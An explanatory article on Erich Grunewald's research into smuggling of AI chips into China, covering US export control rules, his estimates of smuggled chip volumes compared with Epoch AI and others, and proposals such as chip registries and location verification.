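# Erich Grunewald's research on AI chip smuggling and export control enforcement

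## Who is Erich Grunewald, and which chip rules does he study?

Erich Grunewald studies how the United States restricts exports of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and how those chips reach China despite the restrictions. He is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. According to his IAPS staff page, *Erich Grunewald*, he works on the compute policy team and also studies the security of AI data centers. Before moving into policy, he worked as a programmer. He holds degrees in computer engineering and interaction design from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. He was an associate researcher in 2023, when his first report on chip smuggling came out.

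IAPS began in 2023 inside Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI, had funded Rethink Priorities' work on AI governance. This background is relevant to Grunewald's policy recommendations, because people in these circles tend to see control over computing power as one of the few practical ways to influence AI. It matters less for his estimates, whose accuracy depends on their inputs.

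His main publications date from 2023 to 2026. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, written with Michael Aird, appeared in October 2023, and *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* followed that December. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Grunewald and Tim Fist. He has also written about funding for the agency that enforces the controls and about how many AI chips the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC can make. In February 2026 he published an article on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. According to the magazine AI Frontiers' page *Erich Grunewald*, he argues in that article that the US leads in this memory but that gaps in its export policy are helping China catch up.

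Some of his earlier writing, on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, is unrelated to export controls. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), he responded to a prediction that the AI boom was a bubble. He defined a "winter" as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. Investment has risen steeply since, but that is weak evidence that 5% was the right estimate, and the forecast period has years left. *Against LLM Reductionism*, from the same year, disputes the claim that language models are "just" autocomplete or "just" lookup tables. Grunewald agrees that the models learn by predicting the next word, but he argues that this tells us rather little about how they work internally or what they can't do, because experiments had already found models that learned general algorithms and built internal representations of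 the world.

Since 2026 he has also edited *The Substrate*, a newsletter about AI hardware, security and geopolitics. Its entry in the Reletter directory lists him as an author alongside Hamish Low, Dave Banerjee, Onni Aarne and Maxwell K. Roberts. The newsletter is free and comes out on Substack about twice a week.

### What the controls ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces most American export controls. It decides which goods need a licence and for which destinations, rules on licence applications, and investigates violations. It also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies to which suppliers may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers and lets it change its rules without first asking for public comment, so a chip rule can take effect within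 a few days of being announced.

BIS also controls re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A reseller in Malaysia who sends a server full of Nvidia chips to Shenzhen needs US permission, even if the server was never in the US. Nearly all the smuggling Grunewald writes about violates this requirement.

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. It has described their aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage". A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits, one on computing power and one on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured computing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS now calls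 this score total processing performance, or TPP, and the limit was 4,800. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. That speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, which meant it would refuse them unless the applicant showed a good reason for approval.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and the computing power unchanged. These were legal to sell and, for many purposes, nearly as good.

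BIS closed that gap a year later, in rules released on October 17, 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a chip under control. It also added a test of performance density, which is the TPP score divided by the area of the chip. Without this test, a company could have split one forbidden processor into several small ones that each fell below the limit. A second, lower tier covered chips with scores from 2,400, or from 1,600 if they were dense enough. The trade notice *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) records that BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement from the year before. BIS also extended licensing to more than 40 other countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips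 on.

Nvidia designed around this too. Its H20 scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 where the lower tier began. But neither test measured memory. The H20 could read its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text. So the H20 was good for running finished models, though poor for training them.

| Nvidia chip | TPP score | Link speed (GB/s) | What happened to sales to China |
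|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until the rules of October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Legal until the rules of October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled; case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

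### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it would need one for that chip as well. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders. The block lasted until July, when Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. In August, the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales covered by the licences.

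The policy then loosened much further. After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip with the computing power of the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, exceeds them.

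Under these conditions, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States, which is probably a loose cap for a chip on sale there since 2024. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must provide a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

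The softer policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to travel through the US first. It incurs a 25% tariff there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up the trade by restricting imports to push Chinese firms toward domestic chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped and gave no reason. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval. At roughly $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion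 in sales would account for only about 80,000 of them, so if Reuters is right, most of the stockpile must come from other quarters or other sellers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two camps in the dispute over whether the US should sell these chips at all. Anthropic and many China hawks hold that the US has a limited window in which to use its lead in computing power, because AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argues that tighter controls push China to become self-sufficient faster and give up the leverage the US gets from China's dependence on American hardware. In Rhodium's scenarios, if the US ended H200 licences and enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access, its lead in installed computing power over everything available to Chinese firms would double in 2027,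 from six times to twelve. By 2030, the same policy would yield a lead of between five and seventeen times, depending on how well China's own chip factories do.

### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a licence for AI chips going to any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban on shipments to China by opening an office in a place like Singapore and taking delivery there.

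For a while it was unclear whether this requirement was still in force. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into it from an older section of the regulations, as *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* recounts. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement had applied all along, which *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes. The January 2026 rule on the H200 had already suggested this, since it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. Somewhat oddly, Alibaba could therefore get a licence for H200s more easily in Hangzhou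 than in Kuala Lumpur.

The headquarters requirement is separate from the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would extend the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and similar lists to the firms they own. The Affiliates Rule covers many kinds of goods, while the headquarters requirement covers chips and applies even to Chinese companies that are on no list. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

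The headquarters requirement is also weak because a company can change its headquarters on paper. Chris McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Three weeks after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, a newly formed Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. BIS had added the company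 and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay outside China. Until late 2026, a developer in Beijing could lawfully train a model on thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center if someone else owned them. BIS issued an interim rule against this, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced it as a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group calls it the agency's biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

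The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million. That is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Networked sites that work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. BIS said it added those five countries because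 of the risk of diversion.

Even so, a Chinese company can buy AI chips inside the United States, because a domestic sale isn't an export. McGuire points to Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but suppliers can sell to Aivres without a licence, and Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. In early December 2026, McGuire expected Congress to pass three export control bills by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so the administration could not decide to allow those sales during that time.

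## How many AI chips does he estimate were smuggled into China?

In October 2023, Grunewald estimated that smugglers would bring a few hundred controlled AI chips into China that year. In June 2025, he estimated that they had brought in about 140,000 in 2024. Smuggling grew between the two years, but he also changed his assumptions about how much a typical smuggler sells, and the later estimate depends heavily on that change.

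### The forecasts from 2023

In *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), Grunewald and Aird guessed that the number of chips smuggled in 2023 would be in the hundreds, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 5,000. They had very little evidence. Reuters had found vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could get small numbers of Nvidia A100s, and someone had posted a video of four H100s on Chinese social media. Grunewald and Aird thought the total was low because Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800. If Nvidia had been able to supply enough of those, they expected that almost nobody would have smuggled the banned versions.

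Most of their report, though, is about a hypothetical in which people with at least the tacit approval of the Chinese state set out to smuggle chips on a large scale, and the US adds no new countermeasures. Grunewald and Aird estimated that these smugglers could get 5,500 chips in 2025, with an interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

Grunewald and Aird modelled two routes. In one, smugglers set up many shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and each shell company places small orders with local Nvidia distributors. Nvidia's website listed 21 distributors in the ten countries that looked most suitable. They assumed that 60% of distributors would sell to a shell company at any given time, that there would be 1.7 times as many distributors by 2025, that each would have about three shell companies as customers, and that each shell company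 would buy about 100 chips a year. They also assumed that about 2% of the chips would be lost on the way. Their central estimate for this route was 1,500 chips (10 to 190,000). Multiplying the inputs gives about 6,300, and the listed assumptions don't account for the difference, though it is small compared with the width of the interval.

The other route uses real cloud companies as fronts. The companies order servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keep some to rent out, and ship the rest to China. Assuming about two such fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them, Grunewald and Aird estimated 14,000 chips (900 to 210,000). An export enforcement expert told them that the scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years. Their overall estimate of 5,500 falls between the estimates for the two routes and includes a discount because they think smuggling on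 this scale is harder in practice than it looks.

Later that month, Grunewald and Tim Fist published a shorter paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It estimated that a concerted smuggling effort could involve thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, a somewhat higher range. In their 2025 paper, they describe the forecast as a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. They had asked readers to treat it mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

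If Grunewald's later estimate is close to right, both forecasts were much too low. The one in his report with Aird was too low partly because of its timing. Two weeks after the report came out, BIS announced its ban on the A800 and H800, the legal alternatives that had kept smuggling down. Grunewald now calls his older smuggling report outdated and recommends the 2025 paper instead.

### The evidence for 2024

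*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives four lines of evidence that chips were being smuggled on a large scale.

Traders in China shipped over $570 million worth of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. This shows a willingness to ignore US export law, but it is weak evidence about how many Nvidia servers entered China, because these were mostly ordinary chips going in the other direction. The hardware used to train Chinese AI models also suggests demand for foreign chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips. The other 20 did not necessarily use smuggled chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s that it bought while they were still legal.

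Press reports give more direct evidence. The Information uncovered the case that Grunewald and Fist describe in most detail, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center so that Nvidia staff would find the servers there if they came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. The New York Times found a sale worth $103 million, and Singapore's authorities arrested three people over $390 million worth of servers. Other sellers described labelling their shipments as tea or toys. Smuggled chips also cost little more than chips bought legally in the US, and buyers waited only weeks for them. The small markup suggests that banned chips were not scarce in China.

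Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites themselves: Taobao, JD.com and Baidu Tieba, a forum often used as an informal marketplace. They found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, server sellers reported an average of about 1,200 chips and card sellers about 400. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 68,400 chips in servers and 30,000 on cards, or about 98,000 in total, which matches the paper's figure of around 100,000.

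This total is much less reliable than the listings themselves. Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, so the calculation applies their averages to all other sellers on the three sites. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, some listings are probably fake, and several brokers may have been advertising the same shipment. On the other hand, the largest buyers probably negotiate privately rather than through such listings. The total also reflects listings from December 2024, not a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems right.

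### How the model reaches 140,000

Grunewald and Fist estimated the full-year total with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain input at random many times and recording the total each time. They again modelled small shell companies and large cloud fronts, but this time they measured the shell-company route by counting sellers inside China.

The Wall Street Journal had identified about 70 online sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them, and Grunewald and Fist's own search found a similar number. Because the true number could be half or double that, they used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, which suit estimates that could be off by a large factor in either direction, are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month. That comes to roughly 118,000 chips a year, so online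 sellers account for most of the headline figure.

The sales range in the model is a problem because its bottom, 17 chips per seller per month, is the average from the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected (about 200 a year). At that rate, seventy sellers would have moved only 14,000 chips in 2024, a tenth of the published median.

Grunewald and Fist went higher because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, each equal to the yearly sales of 10 to 24 "average" sellers. In a market like this, a few big dealers can easily outsell everyone else combined, and the most professional ones may never talk to a journalist. But Grunewald and Fist concede that reporters are more likely to notice large orders than small ones, which would make the typical seller smaller than the reports suggest. Nobody has counted the big dealers, so the estimate of 140,000 depends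 on a judgment about how many there are and how much they sell.

The 2023 model implied about 64 shell companies buying 100 chips each per year, while the newer one has about 75 sellers moving 1,560 each. A shell company abroad differs from a seller in Shenzhen, but the number of smugglers barely changed between the two models, while the volume per smuggler rose about sixteenfold.

For the cloud fronts, Grunewald and Fist identified roughly ten mid-sized cloud providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumed that no more than a quarter in any country were smuggling. They therefore estimated that there were one to ten fronts. Each would order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, few enough to stay out of the news, and would divert 40% to 99% of them. The midpoints give about 63,000 smuggled chips a year.

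Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route operated on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that cloud fronts did too, so the cloud fronts raise the median only a little. For the remaining 5%, they assumed that the whole framework was wrong and used random noise. The final range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

Their wording is sometimes more confident than their model supports. They write that it is "more likely than not" that smugglers moved over 100,000 chips, which fits a median of 140,000. Elsewhere they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. They also say they probably understate how difficult smuggling is, because they modelled the ways it could succeed but not the ways it could fail.

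### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia responded to the early reports by saying that it insists its customers and partners follow the export rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Huang went further, insisting for years that there was no evidence of any AI chip smuggling.

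This became harder to maintain after Nvidia audited Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". But Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

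By October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, had detected 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, though it couldn't tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia now had a different argument, calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In December, McGuire notes, senators pressed Huang on how Nvidia's chips may have reached China and in what numbers.

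Nvidia sells so many chips that the "drop in the bucket" claim could be true of its sales and Grunewald's estimate could still be correct. None of these statements included its own count. Nvidia often doesn't know where its chips end up after a distributor resells them, so we can't infer much about the amount of smuggling from the fact that Nvidia had seen no evidence of it.

### Epoch AI's estimate

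The most thorough attempt to check Grunewald's number is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch counts an older A100 as about a third of an H100e and a Blackwell-generation B200 as about two and a half.

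Epoch's estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, about a fifth higher than Grunewald's 140,000. The 660,000 figure is almost five times his, but it covers two years and measures computing power instead of the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips as one part of China's supply. Epoch also compares its figures with a 2025 estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at that newsletter.

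| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Chip counts and H100-equivalents (H100e) are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That figure might be Epoch's total of 466,000 chips or Zakaria's 452,000 H100e.

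Epoch made its estimate in two ways, because smugglers must both divert each chip from the legal supply chain and deliver it to a user in China. The diversion method starts from indictments and news investigations. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro prosecution, at about 80,000 chips, and Megaspeed's missing 50,000 account for more than four-fifths of the chips. Epoch then discounts for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. For Megaspeed, it allows that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips reached China.

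Epoch then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that a quarter of diverted chips have been detected, which means multiplying the known cases by four. Epoch bases this guess, which ranges from 10% to 80%, partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The method gives a median of 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the detection rate is its largest source of uncertainty.

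The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist did. Epoch reused their ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) and for sales per seller. It let each seller's volume vary separately, which narrows the result, and raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US blocked H20 sales. It also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. This method gives 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch averaged the two methods, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.

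Epoch's agreement with Grunewald is weaker evidence than it seems, because its resale method uses his assumption about large sellers and Zakaria's projection starts from Grunewald's 2024 figure. Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch feedback on its report. Only the diversion method is a mostly separate check, and it mostly concerns 2025, because about half of the Super Micro chips and most of Megaspeed's missing ones are Blackwells, which Nvidia launched in December 2024. If the allegations hold up, they are good independent evidence that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025. For 2024, the case for 140,000 rather than, say, 50,000 still depends mainly on the vendor model.

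The big cases also suggest that Grunewald was more accurate about smuggling routes in 2023 than in 2025. In the 2023 report, he and Aird expected cloud fronts with bulk orders to move about nine times as many chips as small shell companies. The 2025 paper put the chance that such fronts mattered at only one in five. Megaspeed, if it did smuggle, matches almost exactly the front company described in 2023. However, large schemes may be easier to catch than small ones, so a list of known cases could exaggerate their share.

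### Trade records and newer allegations

Customs statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect this gap if smugglers lied to Malaysian customs but declared the servers accurately in China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian broker's order, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 64,000 chips. But trade partners' figures often disagree for other reasons, such as how each country classifies goods or records shipments that pass through a third port.

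C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found far smaller quantities. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Those contracts were dated between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

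The university purchases averaged about $30,000 per chip. At that price the shipments would have held around 450 chips, bringing the total C4ADS documented to roughly 500, about a thousandth of Epoch's total. This is weak evidence against the larger estimates, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly and would miss servers labeled as tea. Its findings are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips than of how many there are, and C4ADS itself considers it almost certain that they understate the true volume.

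Grunewald cites a much larger allegation, reported by The Information in November 2026. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China, said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would exceed his median estimate for all of 2024. Some of the chips may be the same ones that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. Epoch's April estimate already allowed for large unreported schemes, so this allegation alone isn't a reason to raise the total.

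## Why does enforcement miss smuggled chips, and would more money help?

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which builds it into a server and sells the server to a distributor. The distributor may sell to a reseller, and the reseller to a data center. *The Substrate*, the newsletter Grunewald writes with colleagues, builds its explanation of smuggling on this chain in *How banned AI chips end up in China* (2026). Each company checks only its direct customer. Nvidia vets a large American server maker, while the job of vetting the company that will actually run the chips can fall to a small reseller abroad, which earns money only if the sale goes through. (The argument is the newsletter's and may not be his alone.)

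The law does little to make sellers check further down the supply chain. A company that ships controlled chips to China without a licence breaks the rules whatever it knew. But until November 2026, sales to buyers in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no licence, so a company that sold there was liable for a later diversion only if it knew about it. Legally, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't ignore obvious warning signs. But according to an article in Lawfare, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of positive knowledge, and criminal penalties require a willful violation. A company therefore faces less legal risk if it asks few questions than if it asks many and gets worrying answers.

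Jensen Huang gave senators a similar explanation on December 3, 2026. After years of denials, he said he believed that computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it", and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both statements could be true, because a company can check its own customers as the rules require and its chips can still reach smugglers two sales later.

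### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro prosecution suggests that even a completed inspection can establish little. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, puts the scheme at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips went from the US to a shell buyer in Southeast Asia, then to customers in China. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, surveillance footage allegedly shows two men putting serial-number labels from the real shipments on dummy servers meant to fool inspectors.

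An inspector who only compares serial numbers with paperwork can't confirm where the chips are, because that check locates only the labels. To locate the chips, the inspector would have to switch on the servers and query the chips for their identities. If the allegations are right, the checks also failed to establish the more basic fact of whether the buyer intended to use the servers at all.

But the case doesn't perfectly fit *The Substrate*'s diagnosis, which is mostly about companies that don't look beyond their own customers. Prosecutors charged one of Super Micro's co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and a contractor. If Liaw was involved, the weak point was inside the server maker, and a rule requiring Super Micro to look further down the supply chain would have relied partly on someone who was helping to arrange the diversion.

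The contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Three were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and the fourth was obstruction of justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin in November, but Patel reports that it was delayed until March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could bear on his defense. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a scheme, but a jury still has to decide who else took part.

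### From a chip registry to authorised importers

Grunewald's early proposals were mainly for tracing where chips had gone, but the newest, from *The Substrate*, is for deciding in advance who may buy them.

In 2023, Grunewald and Aird proposed a chip registry, a central record of who owns each controlled chip. If owners had to report every resale, BIS could ask a company to show that it still had the chips registered to it. This would catch a shell company that bought a hundred chips, sent them to Shenzhen and stopped responding. But the registry would work only if inspectors checked in person and could tell real servers from dummies.

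The 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist added three measures, including export notifications, which would require a seller to tell BIS about a shipment of AI chips even when the shipment needs no licence. BIS could then notice that a company founded last month had ordered from five distributors at once, or that a country was importing more chips than its data centers could hold. Each distributor sees only its own orders, so none could spot these patterns alone. False paperwork would get past a notification system unless someone at BIS had time to question it. The licences that BIS has required since November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries go further than notifications because BIS can refuse them.

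Another was location verification. A trusted server in a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while a chip in Singapore could answer in one or two.

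This method checks the chip instead of the label, so dummy servers wouldn't help a smuggler as long as the secret key stays secret. A smuggler could keep the chips offline, but the chips would then stop replying, and BIS would know which buyer to visit. The method is less useful near a border, where a few hundred kilometers of uncertainty can cover two countries. It also can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be.

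The third was rewards for whistleblowers. Much depends on what a company knew, and the best evidence of that is often in its employees' emails and memories, which a registry or timing signal can't capture. Lawfare cites TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which reported a violation only after the research firm TechInsights had examined a Huawei chip and found signs that TSMC had made it. By then, millions of chips had gone to China. If any employees had noticed the violation, a reward might have led one of them to report it earlier.

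In 2026, *The Substrate* proposed allowing sales only to authorised importers. A distributor can now usually sell unless it has a reason not to, but under this system it could sell only to companies that had already passed a review. That would stop a new shell company before its first purchase, whereas a registry would reveal the loss afterwards. A front company with real offices and customers would be harder to stop. Nvidia certified Megaspeed, after all, so a certificate is only as reliable as the vetting behind it. Honest buyers would also have to wait for approval, and the wait would depend on the number of reviewers.

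### What happened to the bills

Location verification has come closest to becoming law. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it, so Foster is the only source for the claim. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist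 AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, though the industry could still object to the cost or to particular methods.

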